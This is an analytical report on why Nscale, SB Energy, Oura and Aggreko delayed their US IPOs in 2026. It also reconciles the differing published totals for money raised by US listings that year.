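Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale fails to get the financing or does not bring the project into service on time. Nscale disclosed these conditions in its registration statement, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a Chinese summary of a press report of 3 December. Lenders would be relying on Anthropic's payments to be repaid, but Anthropic is bound to pay only if the lenders provide the money and the builders keep to the schedule. IPO investors would have put in money before either the financing or the schedule was certain, and the full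 $3 billion from the IPO would have covered a tenth of the project's cost.

Even if Nscale finds the money, the contract may leave it little profit. If it borrowed $30 billion at 8% interest and repaid the loan in equal yearly instalments over the contract's six years, it would pay lenders about $38.9 billion. That would leave $5.7 billion of Anthropic's $44.6 billion for power, staff, repairs and profit. At 10% it would pay $41.3 billion and have $3.3 billion left, about 40% less. The real terms will certainly differ, and the buildings and power plant should still be worth a good deal after six years, though the chips probably will not.

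That makes the bond market almost as important to Nscale as the stock market. In October, yields rose sharply on some bonds of CoreWeave, a listed US neocloud. The rise led other data centre developers to reconsider their listings, according to 智通财经's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026).

### Nscale's delay to 2027

Nscale had not opened a roadshow by the end of October. In mid-October Microsoft, another of its main customers, cancelled a UK data centre project. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) treated the cancellation as a threat to the listing. On 10 November *The Telegraph* reported that executives were considering pausing the listing until 2027. Reuters could not verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026).

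Two days later Nscale filed an amended registration statement, still without a price. In it, the company wrote, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth." Companies often include such sentences among their risk factors, but Nscale's debt had also risen from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September. The company said it would need more financing in 2027, having earlier said that its resources would last at least 12 months. Justin Osofsky, the chief operating officer, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete, according to people familiar with the company cited in the 3 December report.

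According to the same people, Nscale is now considering a listing in the first quarter of 2027, most likely in March, although the date could still change. The reports of the delay quote no explanation from the company. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to weakened confidence in AI infrastructure and obstacles at sites in the UK and Norway, but does not cite Nscale for either reason.

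The age of Nscale's accounts also limits when it can list. It filed its amendment on 12 November, the last day it could use half-year accounts. To list in December, it would have needed full third-quarter accounts instead of the preliminary figures it gave. Third-quarter accounts become too old in mid-February, about 45 days after the financial year ends, so a March listing requires accounts for all of 2026. Investors will then be able to compare the year's actual revenue with the $1.5 billion forecast.

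Nscale's managers had hoped for a valuation above $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion, according to 东方财富网's account of the 3 December report. This gap is the most specific evidence about why Nscale waited. The investors' range is 10% to 30% above the March valuation, although Nscale had since signed the Anthropic contract and more than doubled its order book. At $16 billion, raising $3 billion would mean selling 19% of the company instead of 9%.

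Low valuations were already circulating by 20 October, before Anthropic had published its S-1 and before November's selloff in AI shares. In a blog post, *What the Price Believes*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) tested reported valuations of $16 billion to $35 billion against Nscale's registration statement. It estimated that Nscale is worth about $16 billion if it delivers its signed contracts. Any higher price assumes that customers fill the Monarch campus and that Nscale then secures the financing. This is one analyst's model, but its estimate matches the bottom of the investors' range. Those investors may have been willing to pay for Nscale's signed business and very little for its plans beyond that.

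Nscale could refuse in October because it had found money elsewhere. In September it agreed to issue more than $3 billion of convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. This was about as much as the IPO was meant to raise. Nvidia committed $2 billion of it, twice what Nscale had disclosed in its first filing.

Relying on Nvidia also carries risks for Nscale. On the day of the amended filing, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and venture investors and founders expected the company to make fewer deals afterwards, according to The Information, as cited by Dina. Nvidia owns shares in Nscale and supplies its chips, but Nscale warned that Nvidia is not obliged to give it priority or better prices.

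The owners of Bamboo and Cumberland Farms could wait for a better price without much harm, but Nscale needs tens of billions of dollars to keep its largest customer. People familiar with the plans said a listing would also give it access to a wider range of lenders. Nscale had much to gain from listing and several clear weeks in October to do it, so it most likely delayed because the terms on offer were poor.

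### SB Energy

SB Energy is an energy company that has moved into data centres. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, controls the company, which plans a huge data centre in Ohio for OpenAI, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Nvidia invested $3 billion, and OpenAI invested $500 million and received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Both amounts come from DoNews' *SB Energy拟本周提交IPO申请，目标募资50亿至70亿美元* (2026), a machine-written summary of foreign press reports, so they are less certain than the rest.

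According to the same summary, SB Energy had more than $400 billion in contracts for nearly nine gigawatts of capacity, of which 800 megawatts were under construction. By October the reported contract total was $430 billion, four times Nscale's. SB Energy had no operating data centres and no data centre revenue, so the roughly $139 million it took in during the first half of 2026 must have come from its energy business.

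SB Energy's net loss for the half-year was about $3.2 billion, 23 times its revenue. Construction spending is unlikely to explain such a loss, because companies record the cost of a new building as an asset and spread it over later years. Non-cash charges could explain more of it. For example, when accounting rules treat warrants as a debt, a rise in the company's value increases that debt, and the company must book the increase as a loss. If OpenAI's warrants or similar arrangements account for much of the $3.2 billion, the loss is a poor guide to how fast SB Energy is using up cash.

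SB Energy's valuation was harder to defend. Reports of the valuation it sought ranged from $50 billion to about $60 billion, or roughly 180 to 215 times its annual revenue at the first-half rate. Buyers would have been paying almost entirely for future rent from tenants that also had a stake in the company. SoftBank is an owner and a tenant, OpenAI is a shareholder and a tenant, and SoftBank is also a large investor in OpenAI. If OpenAI had trouble raising money, SB Energy's rent and its backers' finances could suffer at the same time.

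Nscale has a milder form of the same problem. It is taking a stake in Figure AI, a robot maker that has agreed to rent up to 100,000 chips from Nscale.

SB Energy could have opened its roadshow in mid-September. Instead it filed an amended registration statement on 21 September, the same week that reports appeared of investor resistance and further questions from the SEC. Two days later Bloomberg still expected the roadshow to begin once the SEC finished its review, according to a Korean version of its story by 황 (2026), in *[미국 특징주] SB에너지, IPO 착수...SEC 심사 마무리되면 로드쇼*. If the SEC's questions had been the only obstacle, a short delay to October would have been enough, when neither the Federal Reserve's September meeting nor Anthropic's listing would have been in the way. But on 22 October The Information reported that SB Energy was considering December or the following year. It had not listed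 by 6 December.

By then the press had begun to attribute the delay to the market instead of the regulator. 智通财经 linked it to fading interest in data centre and AI cloud listings, and noted that Firmus, an Australian cloud company, had withdrawn its IPO plans earlier in October.

Large contract totals did little to persuade investors in either case. At a $60 billion valuation, SB Energy was asking for about 14 cents per dollar of signed contracts. Nscale was asking for 34 cents at a $35 billion valuation, and investors offered 15 to 18 cents. Investors balked at SB Energy's price even though it was lower, on this measure, than what they offered for Nscale. The contracts are not closely comparable, however, because Nscale supplies expensive chips that wear out or become obsolete, while SB Energy's leases may run much longer.

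### Competition for money and doubts about price

Nscale's $3 billion offering was less than 4% of the size of Anthropic's. A fund saving cash for Anthropic could have ordered fewer Nscale shares, or none, and the banks would have struggled to find enough buyers. Instead, investors reportedly valued the company at little more than half of what its managers wanted. A fund with a better use for its cash will also ask for a discount, but nearly half is a lot to attribute to that, especially when Nscale had no financing for its main project and its revenue was far behind forecast.

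The investors could also buy into the same business more cheaply through CoreWeave and Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, which are already listed and have working data centres. When those companies' shares fall, even a fund with plenty of cash will pay less for Nscale. Both stocks fell heavily in November, which helps to explain why Nscale did not return to the market that month, but the fall came too late to explain the low valuations of October.

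Anthropic's IPO also helped Nscale, whose biggest customer is Anthropic. Anthropic raised about $79 billion, before fees, from the shares it sold itself, which made it better able to pay Nscale $7.4 billion a year. The IPO also made Anthropic's finances public, so Nscale's lenders could examine them. On that reasoning, Nscale stood to gain from listing after Anthropic. The gain is limited, because the contract's weak point is Nscale's ability to finance and build the site, and Anthropic's money does not help with that unless Anthropic chooses to pay in advance.

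Anthropic's IPO may have drawn some money away from both companies. Investors made low bids for Nscale while large funds were preparing for that IPO, the biggest in history. A fund that wanted to own something in AI could reasonably have preferred Anthropic to Nscale, one of its suppliers, or to SB Energy, a landlord to its main rival. However, reports about both companies attribute investors' reluctance to price, financing and unbuilt sites.

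The one direct report of Anthropic affecting a company's decision about when to list concerns SB Energy. Its managers were watching Anthropic's IPO closely while they chose between December and 2027, according to 财联社's *SB Energy考虑推迟IPO至12月或明年 密切关注Anthropic上市表现* (2026). A strong reception for Anthropic would have suggested that investors still wanted AI shares, and a weak one would have saved SB Energy from an expensive failure. In August the press had described companies hurrying to list before Anthropic, but by late October SB Energy had a reason to let Anthropic list first.

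## Oura and Aggreko: a consumer company and a power supplier

Oura and Aggreko were easier to value than Nscale or SB Energy. Both sold established products and reported a net profit in their latest accounts, and neither needed tens of billions of dollars to keep a customer. Oura stopped its offering hours before it was due to set the price. Aggreko filed publicly in August but had not named a price range by late November.

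### Oura's profit and its $924 million loss

Oura began in Finland in 2013 and moved its legal home to the US in March 2026. It sells rings that track heart health, activity and sleep, along with a monthly subscription that unlocks most of the measurements. SiliconANGLE's *Smart ring maker Oura files for IPO as revenue jumps 74%* (2026) reports revenue of $1.21 billion for the nine months to 30 June, 74% more than a year earlier. Rings brought in 80% of that revenue and memberships the rest, according to Renaissance Capital's *Oura Farming* (2026).

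Press reports gave very different results for those nine months. *OpenAI punted. Anthropic stalled. The hottest imminent IPO fits on your finger* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported net income of $60.8 million, up from $1.6 million. *Smart Ring Maker Oura Files for US IPO as Revenue Surges* (Patnaik, 2026) reported a net loss attributable to stockholders of $924.3 million.

Both figures are correct. Oura had bought back shares from early investors for far more than their value in its accounts. Accounting rules treat the excess much like a dividend to the sellers, not an expense, so it leaves net income unchanged but reduces what is left for other shareholders. The excess came to about $985 million, the gap between the two figures, and Oura borrowed part of the money, according to The Next Web's *Oura’s $924m loss is the price of buying back its own shares*. SiliconANGLE put the early investors' sales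 of preferred shares at $1.09 billion. If those are the same shares, Oura's accounts had valued them at about a tenth of that.

The loss means that a great deal of cash had recently gone to early shareholders, not that Oura loses money on rings. *Oura delays IPO* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Oura raised more than $900 million in 2025 at a valuation of roughly $11 billion, and planned to spend the money on new health features. The buyback cost about as much as that funding round raised.

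Oura also expected revenue to grow by 90% in its financial year, which ended on 30 September. It had taken in $907.9 million the year before, so it was expecting about $1.73 billion. To reach that, it would have needed roughly $515 million in the last quarter, up from $210 million in the same quarter of 2025. Growth would have jumped from 74% to about 145% in a single quarter.

Much of that probably came from a new model, the Ring 5, which also helped lift the number of paid members to 5.7 million. People who were going to replace an old ring anyway tend to do it when a new model comes out. Investors therefore had to guess how much of last quarter's growth would continue into 2027, when Oura might have no new ring to sell.

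### Where the money would have gone

In August, Bloomberg reported that Oura might raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of more than $16 billion, according to Athletech News' *Smart Ring Maker Oura Seeks Up to $3 Billion in IPO*. Oura filed publicly on 3 September and opened its roadshow on 21 September with a smaller offering of 50 million shares at $40 to $44 each. Oura was selling 13.5 million of the shares, and existing investors, including the venture capital firms Forerunner and Lifeline, were selling the other 36.5 million, according to *Smart ring maker Oura delays $15bn Nasdaq float* (Young, 2026).

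| Offer price | To Oura | To existing owners | Total, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $540 million | $1.46 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $42 (midpoint) | $567 million | $1.53 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $44 | $594 million | $1.61 billion | $2.2 billion |

Oura would have had a market value of $13.5 billion at the midpoint of its price range, according to the Associated Press' *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026). Reports of $15 billion or more use the top of the range and include shares that employees and others could still acquire, for example through stock options.

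Of every $100 that investors paid, only $27 would have gone to Oura, which planned to spend it on technology and working capital, among other things. The other $73 would have gone to existing shareholders who were selling. This matters to buyers because they become part-owners of whatever the company receives. The sellers also know the business better than the buyers do, so buyers have to wonder why they are selling.

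The split also made it harder for Oura to cut its price. Primack (2026) wrote in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO* that the large share sold by insiders "put a premium on pricing". At $36 a share, Oura would have received $81 million less than at the midpoint, and could have made that up by issuing 2.25 million more shares, less than 1% of the company. The existing owners would have received $219 million less, and could have made it up only by selling more of their own shares at the lower price, so they had good reason to keep the shares and wait.

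On a more favorable reading, the insiders' sales were ordinary and gave little indication of how the owners viewed the company. At the midpoint valuation Oura would have had about 321 million shares, so the existing owners were selling about 12% of what they held. Venture funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, and Oura was 13 years old.

In February, Oura completed a $534 million tender offer, which let existing shareholders sell some of their shares before any IPO. Bloomberg's *Smart Ring Maker Oura Said to Plan Tender Offer at 25% Discount* (2026) reported that the planned price was about 25% below that of the $11 billion funding round, which implies a valuation of about $8.25 billion. Seven months later, Oura was asking IPO investors to pay about 63% more. Its paid membership had almost doubled in a year, which justifies some of the increase, but a fund could reasonably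 ask why it should pay so much more than the buyers in February.

### Why Oura postponed

Oura postponed its offering on 29 September, hours before it was due to price the shares. It blamed "uncertainty in the IPO market" and said it was delaying "despite strong demand".

Bloomberg reported that Oura's offering drew orders for about four times the shares available. Primack and Chittum (2026), in *Why Oura really pulled its IPO*, put the figure at about five times, citing one person, or possibly two, familiar with the deal. By either figure, demand relative to the shares available was higher than for SpaceX's offering, which drew orders for a little over three times the shares on sale.

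Such multiples are a poor guide to price because funds pad their orders for popular deals. The same source told Primack that Oura could not get the price it wanted, and Primack added that being five times oversubscribed did not mean investors would pay the top of the range. Bloomberg also reported that some potential buyers stayed out because of the valuation. Oura could therefore have had strong demand at $35 and much less at $42. It most likely could have sold the shares, but only for less than its owners would accept.

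Outside observers doubted that the market was to blame. Jay Ritter, director of the University of Florida's IPO Initiative, told Chittum that companies "always blame it on market conditions" and never admit to unrealistic expectations about their worth. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, called the explanation a stretch because the market had been "remarkably stable". The S&P 500 index of large US companies was up more than 13% for the year and close to its record.

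Luria was describing the stock market as a whole, which can do well while investors turn down new listings. Primack's source partly blamed market turmoil, citing swings in bond yields and oil prices. That source probably knew more about the orders than Ritter or Luria did, but may also have wanted to protect the company's reputation.

The best evidence against the market explanation is Accelevation, the data centre supplier that began trading the next day. It raised $540 million, exactly what Oura would have raised by selling its own 13.5 million shares at $40. Investors were still willing to buy an offering of that size, at least from a company in a different business. Oura's offering was almost four times as large because its existing owners also wanted to sell shares.

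The midpoint price would have valued Oura at almost eight times its expected revenue for the year and about 166 times its annualized profit from the first nine months. Kat Siu of IPOX, a firm that creates stock indexes of newly listed companies, told Chittum that such a price could be justified for an "AI-enabled digital-health platform" but was "pretty hefty" for a ring manufacturer. Oura still looked more like a ring manufacturer, since 80% of its revenue came from hardware. Luria compared it to the exercise-bike maker Peloton and the camera maker GoPro, whose shares had fallen more than 82% and 94% from their offer prices. Both are failures chosen in hindsight, but investors who lost money on them may well have made the same comparison.

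The headline on Chittum's article also mentioned "an Apple-sized threat". Athletech News reported that Apple was working on several wearable devices that use AI, and that Samsung had introduced a ring two years earlier. Oura sold 3.6 million rings in the year to June, about 2% of the world's wearable devices, and made less than a fifth of its hardware revenue outside the US. Apple could reach far more customers. But investors knew about Apple before Oura set its price range, so competition can help explain a low bid but not why Oura changed its mind on the last day, and Primack's account does not mention Apple.

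Lawsuits gave investors another reason to want a discount. According to The Next Web, Omni MedSci was suing Oura for about $120 million, a former chief executive had two suits pending, and a class action accused Oura of overstating the accuracy of its sleep tracking. SGI Europe considered the class action especially awkward because Oura wanted investors to value it for its health data. Oura's professional fees, mostly for patent and similar disputes, rose by $48.3 million in the nine months, an increase equal to about four-fifths of its net income.

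Price is the best supported of these explanations. It is the only one common to Primack's source, Bloomberg's reporting and the outside observers, and it explains how Oura could have plenty of orders and still not sell.

Oura gave no new date and had not listed by 6 December. In mid-November its June accounts became too old for a listing, so it now needs audited accounts for the full financial year, which ended the day after it postponed. Those accounts will show how much the Ring 5 added to its results.

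### Aggreko's business and filing

Aggreko, based in Glasgow, rents out generators, batteries, and heating and cooling equipment. It supplies power to Formula One races and the Glastonbury music festival, but events now account for only a small part of its earnings, according to Sky News' *Temporary power supplier Aggreko to file for US listing* (2026). Its revenue was $3.4 billion in 2025, according to Renaissance Capital's *UK-based power equipment and services provider Aggreko files* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it earned $80 million on revenue of $1.92 billion, after losing $189 million on revenue of $1.5 billion a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *UK power equipment rental firm Aggreko files for US IPO* (2026).

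Data centres have contributed a lot to this growth, according to *Sims Crane & Equipment Names Former CFO of the Year* (2026), a news item in the trade magazine RER that also covers Aggreko. Customers rent generating capacity while they wait for a grid connection, according to Modern Power Systems. A shortage of connections can delay a developer such as SB Energy, but it brings work to Aggreko. Aggreko can also move its generators elsewhere when a customer leaves, and it has more than 14,000 customers in over 80 countries. A slowdown in data centre construction would hurt it much less than it would hurt Nscale.

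Two private equity firms, TDR Capital and I Squared Capital, took Aggreko off the London Stock Exchange in 2021. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises I Squared and TDR Capital* (2021) valued its shares at about £2.3 billion. Bloomberg put the deal at $3.6 billion, somewhat more at the exchange rate of the time, possibly because it included debt. In 2026, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that a listing could value Aggreko at about $15 billion, roughly four times what the owners paid, while Sky News reported around $20 billion.

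They had reason to think investors would pay it. In the previous year, two other industrial companies that serve data centres, Innio and Madison Air Solutions, had each raised more than $2.5 billion in their listings. Renaissance Capital estimated that Aggreko would raise $1.5 billion, or 10% of the company at a $15 billion valuation. Unlike Oura, Aggreko planned to sell new shares and keep the money. Bankers told Sky News that the owners intended to keep the vast majority of their shares until after the IPO.

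Aggreko (2026) announced its public filing on 24 August. It had not yet decided on the timing, the number of shares or the price range, and said the offering was "subject to market conditions". Sky News reported that the filing left Aggreko free to choose when to list over the next 12 months.

In late November, Renaissance Capital's *Aggreko* still gave the company's status as "Filed", with no price range or number of shares. No listing had been reported by 6 December, so Aggreko has no offer price or trading record.

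Aggreko had not given up its plan to go public, though. On 8 October the engine maker INNIO (2026), which had listed earlier, announced that it had extended its supply partnership with Aggreko to 2031. In November Aggreko told the SEC that Albert Manifold would become a director in connection with the IPO, according to The Irish Times' *Ousted BP chair Albert Manifold to join Aggreko board after IPO* (2026). Manifold formerly ran the building materials company CRH and had lost his job as chairman of BP in May.

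Aggreko announced no postponement and gave no reason for waiting. When Oura stopped, Primack noted that other companies had "informally delayed" their offerings, and Aggreko fits that description. Renaissance Capital's Kennedy described a pattern in which mature, profitable companies still go public when fear about AI rises. By that pattern, Aggreko should have been able to list. Investors may have told its owners that they would pay less than $15 billion, or the owners may have preferred to wait. Aggreko never named a price, so its case is much weaker evidence than Oura's of what investors would have accepted.

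### How the two companies compare

| | Oura | Aggreko |
|---|---|---|
| Latest revenue | $1.21 billion in nine months, up 74% | $1.92 billion in six months, up 28% |
| Net income in that period | $60.8 million | $80 million |
| Valuation sought or reported | $13.5 billion at the midpoint | $15–20 billion |
| Debt | Borrowed part of the cost of its share buyback | No figure in press reports of the filing |
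| Link to AI | Uses AI to interpret health data | Rents power and cooling equipment to data centres |
| Who was selling | Existing owners, 73% of the shares | Mainly the company, under the August plan |
| Outcome by 6 December | Postponed hours before pricing | No price range or listing reported |

Both companies kept about 4 or 5 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, but Oura was growing much faster. Aggreko's reported valuation was about four to five times its annualized first-half revenue, while Oura sought almost eight times.

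Debt makes that comparison less certain. Private equity firms usually borrow part of the money for a buyout and leave the debt with the company they buy. If the $15 billion figure includes a lot of debt, Aggreko's shares are worth much less than $15 billion. Bought-out companies also often use IPO money to repay loans, which makes them safer but leaves less to spend on new equipment.

Doubts about AI also cannot fully explain why Oura failed to get the price it wanted, because it had no data centres to finance. Hale, its chief executive, had called the company's approach to AI "a pretty big moat", meaning an advantage that rivals would struggle to copy, but Garfinkle wrote that Oura "won't be an AI IPO".

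### Whether Anthropic affected their timing

Neither company named Anthropic as a reason for its timing. Bloomberg, not Oura, made the connection to Anthropic and the midterms in an August story about the company.

Several of the bankers who had predicted a busy autumn had a direct interest in these offerings. Barclays, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Deutsche Bank were underwriters for Aggreko, and Morgan Stanley was also a lead bank for Oura. Stowe, Molloy, Moriarty and Shah, who work for those four banks, spoke about the market in general and did not link either company's date to Anthropic. When Shah said investors would be interested in power cooling, his bank was helping to sell shares in a company that rents out power and cooling equipment.

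Aggreko's owners were planning a US listing before any date for Anthropic's IPO had been reported. Bloomberg's *TDR, I Squared Said to Seek Bank Pitches for US IPO* (2026) reported on 18 March that they were asking banks to pitch for a listing in the second half of 2026. Nine days later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic might list in October. Aggreko filed confidentially on 15 May, about two weeks before Anthropic did.

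Oura changed its plans more abruptly. In January Bloomberg reported that the tender offer would let it stay private for longer, but by 21 May it had filed confidentially for an IPO (Bloomberg, *Oura Files Confidentially for IPO as Smart Ring Sales Surge*, 2026). The press had begun to report on Anthropic's plans by then, so Oura could have been reacting to them. But its sales were also growing very fast, which is reason enough to list, and Bloomberg's May story pointed to the growing popularity of wearable devices.

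Oura opened its roadshow three days after the report that Anthropic had moved to November, so it no longer had much need to hurry. It completed its meetings and received several times the orders it needed, so the complaint that funds had no time for other companies does not apply to Oura. Some funds may have offered less because they were saving cash for Anthropic, but neither Oura nor Primack's source gave that as a reason.

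Aggreko had even more time. It could have opened a roadshow at any point from 8 September until Anthropic began marketing two months later, but apparently did not. If its main aim had been to list before Anthropic, it would probably have tried, unless its owners already knew they would not get the price they wanted.

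## How much money US listings raised in 2026

Many companies postponed their offerings in a year when US IPOs raised more money than ever before. One reported total is $160.6 billion, described as a record. The figure's original source has not been found, so it is unclear who compiled it or what its cut-off date was. Bloomberg is the most likely compiler, since its 31 August story on the rush to list used its own IPO data. But the figure does not appear in the text in Advisor Perspectives or in 杨's fuller Chinese summary.

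The $160.6 billion figure is easy to confuse with a February forecast by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which predicted that 120 IPOs would raise a record $160 billion in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US IPO proceeds to quadruple to record US$160bil in 2026, says Goldman* (2026). The similarity is probably a coincidence. Other published totals give a fair idea of what the $160.6 billion includes.

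### The published totals

The SEC (2026) counted 208 IPOs in the first half of 2026, raising "over $137 billion". *美國上半年IPO募資飆近4倍 達1379億美元* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the amount as $137.9 billion. The accounting firm PwC's total for the same six months was much lower, according to CFO Dive (2026), while the advisory firm Stout (2026) reported a total close to the SEC's.

Renaissance Capital's running total appeared in July in Axios' *U.S. IPO market poised to break records* (2026) and again in the firm's autumn preview. The latest count comes from Dealogic, which tracks share sales. On Anthropic's first day of trading, Reuters analysed Dealogic's data, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026) reported that listings had raised $201.8 billion on the Nasdaq exchange and $20.8 billion on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

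| Compiler | Period in 2026 | Total | IPOs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | To 30 June | $114.1 billion | 65 | Excludes blank-cheque companies |
| Stout | To 30 June | $134.2 billion | 186 | Appears to include blank-cheque companies; SpaceX at $75 billion |
| SEC | To 30 June | $137.9 billion | 208 | Appears to include blank-cheque companies and very small offerings |
| Renaissance Capital | To mid-July | $141.2 billion | Not given | Includes SK Hynix |
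| Renaissance Capital | To 8 September | $146 billion | Not given | $71 billion without SpaceX |
| Unknown, probably Bloomberg | Unknown | $160.6 billion | Not given | Probably SpaceX at $86.2 billion, and SK Hynix |
| Dealogic | To 19 November | $222.6 billion | 106 | Includes Anthropic; probably excludes SK Hynix |

### Why they differ

Blank-cheque companies, or special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), account for most of the gap between the first-half totals. A SPAC has no business of its own and raises money from the public to merge with a private company. The 2025 figures show their effect. Stout counted 347 IPOs that year and Renaissance Capital 202, a difference of 145. An earlier review by Stout (2026) counted 141 SPACs in 2025, which explains almost all of the difference. Stout's total for the money raised was $66.8 billion and Renaissance Capital's was $44.0 billion, so the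 extra listings raised about $160 million each on average.

For the first half of 2026, Stout counted 121 more listings than PwC and $20.1 billion more raised. That averages about $166 million per extra listing, which again suggests that the extra listings were SPACs.

Many compilers also leave out offerings below a minimum size. The accounting firm EY (2026) counted 62 US IPOs of more than $50 million in the first half, close to PwC's 65. A minimum greatly reduces the number of IPOs but hardly affects the total raised, because a hundred offerings of $10 million each raise only $1 billion.

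Over-allotment shares, by contrast, leave the number of IPOs unchanged but add $11.2 billion to the total for SpaceX alone. Renaissance Capital's total falls from $146 billion to $71 billion without SpaceX, so the firm must count that offering at $75 billion, its size at pricing. The firm says its ranking of the largest US IPOs also leaves out over-allotment shares. S&P Global (2026), like Bloomberg, includes them and counts the SpaceX offering at $86.2 billion.

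The SEC's release does not give its figure for SpaceX, but it is more likely to be $75 billion than $86.2 billion. If the SEC used the higher figure, the other 207 IPOs in its count would have raised $51.7 billion, less than the $59.2 billion Stout reports for 185 IPOs other than SpaceX.

The last big difference concerns SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, which raised $26.5 billion when it listed in the US in early July. 杨 had reported in June that it was planning to raise roughly $29 billion. The company's shares already traded in South Korea, so on a strict definition this was not an IPO, but Renaissance Capital counts it as one. Adding $26.5 billion to PwC's first-half total gives $140.6 billion, almost exactly Renaissance Capital's figure for mid-July.

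Including SK Hynix changes the total more than most of the other choices do. It raised more than the Chinese internet company Alibaba, whose $25.0 billion was the US record before 2026, according to S&P Global. SpaceX had broken that record a month before SK Hynix listed.

Two other published figures cover more than new US listings. Bloomberg's $251 billion for the US up to 26 June, which Quartz (2026) also reported, includes share sales by companies that were already listed. The largest was an $85 billion sale by Google's parent, Alphabet. PwC's $227.3 billion from 836 listings, reported in Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026), covers the whole world up to about the end of September.

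### Reconstructing the $160.6 billion

Replacing $75 billion with $86.2 billion for SpaceX in Renaissance Capital's September total gives about $157 billion, which leaves $3.4 billion unexplained. Banks probably bought over-allotment shares in other offerings too. If they had bought the usual maximum of 15% in all of them, that would have added more than $10 billion, and a third of that would be enough to close the gap.

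The $160.6 billion therefore fits a Bloomberg count from around the end of August that includes SK Hynix and excludes SPACs. Bloomberg also excluded SPACs from its $251 billion figure. The count could be later, because the smaller companies that listed in September and October could have raised the missing $3.4 billion. But it must have ended before Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, or the total would have been above $220 billion.

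Dealogic's total almost certainly includes Anthropic. EconoTimes wrote that the debut "widened" Nasdaq's lead, which implies that it was counted. Without Anthropic, other companies would have had to raise about $65 billion or more between early September and mid-November, when most of the large candidates were postponing their listings.

Subtracting Anthropic's $81.3 billion from Dealogic's total leaves $141.3 billion for everyone else, less than Renaissance Capital had counted ten weeks earlier. Because a running total can only grow, Dealogic must be leaving something out, most likely SK Hynix. Removing SK Hynix from Renaissance Capital's September figure and counting SpaceX in full gives $130.7 billion. Autumn listings and other over-allotment shares could plausibly make up the remaining $10.6 billion.

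Dealogic's figure could still rise, because Anthropic's banks had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, worth $12.2 billion at the offer price. If they buy them all, the offering will reach $93.5 billion and overtake SpaceX's on every measure. None of these totals should include the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately at the same time to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

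### A record made by a few companies

SpaceX raised 54% of the $160.6 billion. Other US IPOs raised $74.4 billion, or $47.9 billion excluding SK Hynix. The AI chip designer Cerebras Systems raised $6.4 billion in May. Together, the three companies raised about three-quarters of the record total.

Anthropic's listing made the year's fundraising even more concentrated. Anthropic and SpaceX raised between 70% and 75% of the $222.6 billion Dealogic counted, depending on whether that total includes SpaceX's over-allotment shares. The other 104 companies raised $55 billion to $66 billion. Anthropic and SpaceX both listed on Nasdaq, whose $181 billion lead over the NYSE in money raised was the widest since Dealogic began tracking it in 1995. Without the two companies, the lead would have been $25 billion or less.

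The previous record year was 2021, when US IPOs raised $142.4 billion, according to Renaissance Capital figures reported by Axios. By the same firm's method, 2026 was 2.5% ahead in early September. The $160.6 billion total would put the lead at 13%, but most of the gap between the two percentages comes from counting SpaceX's extra shares. Without SpaceX, companies had raised half as much as in 2021. Without SK Hynix as well, they had raised $44.5 billion, about the same as in all of 2025.

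The September record also depended on ignoring inflation and excluding SPACs. Consumer prices have risen by roughly a fifth since 2021, so that year's $142.4 billion would be about $170 billion in 2026 money. In addition, 613 SPACs listed in 2021, the peak of the SPAC boom. Even if they were only as large on average as 2025's extra listings, they would have raised nearly $100 billion, putting 2021 far ahead of the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's offering took 2026 past 2021 even after adjusting for inflation, but with SPACs included, either year could still be ahead.

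Listings outside the US did not set a record. Companies had raised $201 billion worldwide by mid-July, according to Renaissance Capital figures in Axios, compared with $394 billion in all of 2021. The US share had roughly doubled, from 36% to 70%.

### What this meant for smaller companies

The record came in a first half when many companies were able to list. EY counted 62 offerings above $50 million, up from 34 a year earlier, and the number above $1 billion rose from four to 12. PwC's total was more than seven times that of the first half of 2025, and at least 2.4 times as high without SpaceX's $75 billion. In June, 18 IPOs besides SpaceX's raised $11.7 billion, according to S&P Global, compared with $4.2 billion from ten in June 2025. The June figure does not separate companies that listed before SpaceX from those that listed after, so it cannot show whether investors had money left after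 buying SpaceX shares.

Fundraising then slowed. Renaissance Capital's total grew by less than $5 billion between mid-July and 8 September, though late summer is always slow. In June Keith Canton of JPMorgan expected at least ten more IPOs above $1 billion in the second half, according to 杨. By the end of August Bloomberg had counted 16 for the year, about four more than EY had counted by the end of June. Grice wrote in early October that the market's momentum had "crashed", when the total raised was at a record.

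Even so, the 104 companies that listed in 2026 besides SpaceX and Anthropic raised at least $55 billion. Dealogic counted 155 IPOs on the two exchanges in 2017, which raised $38.1 billion in total. The 2026 companies therefore raised more than twice as much on average, before allowing for inflation.

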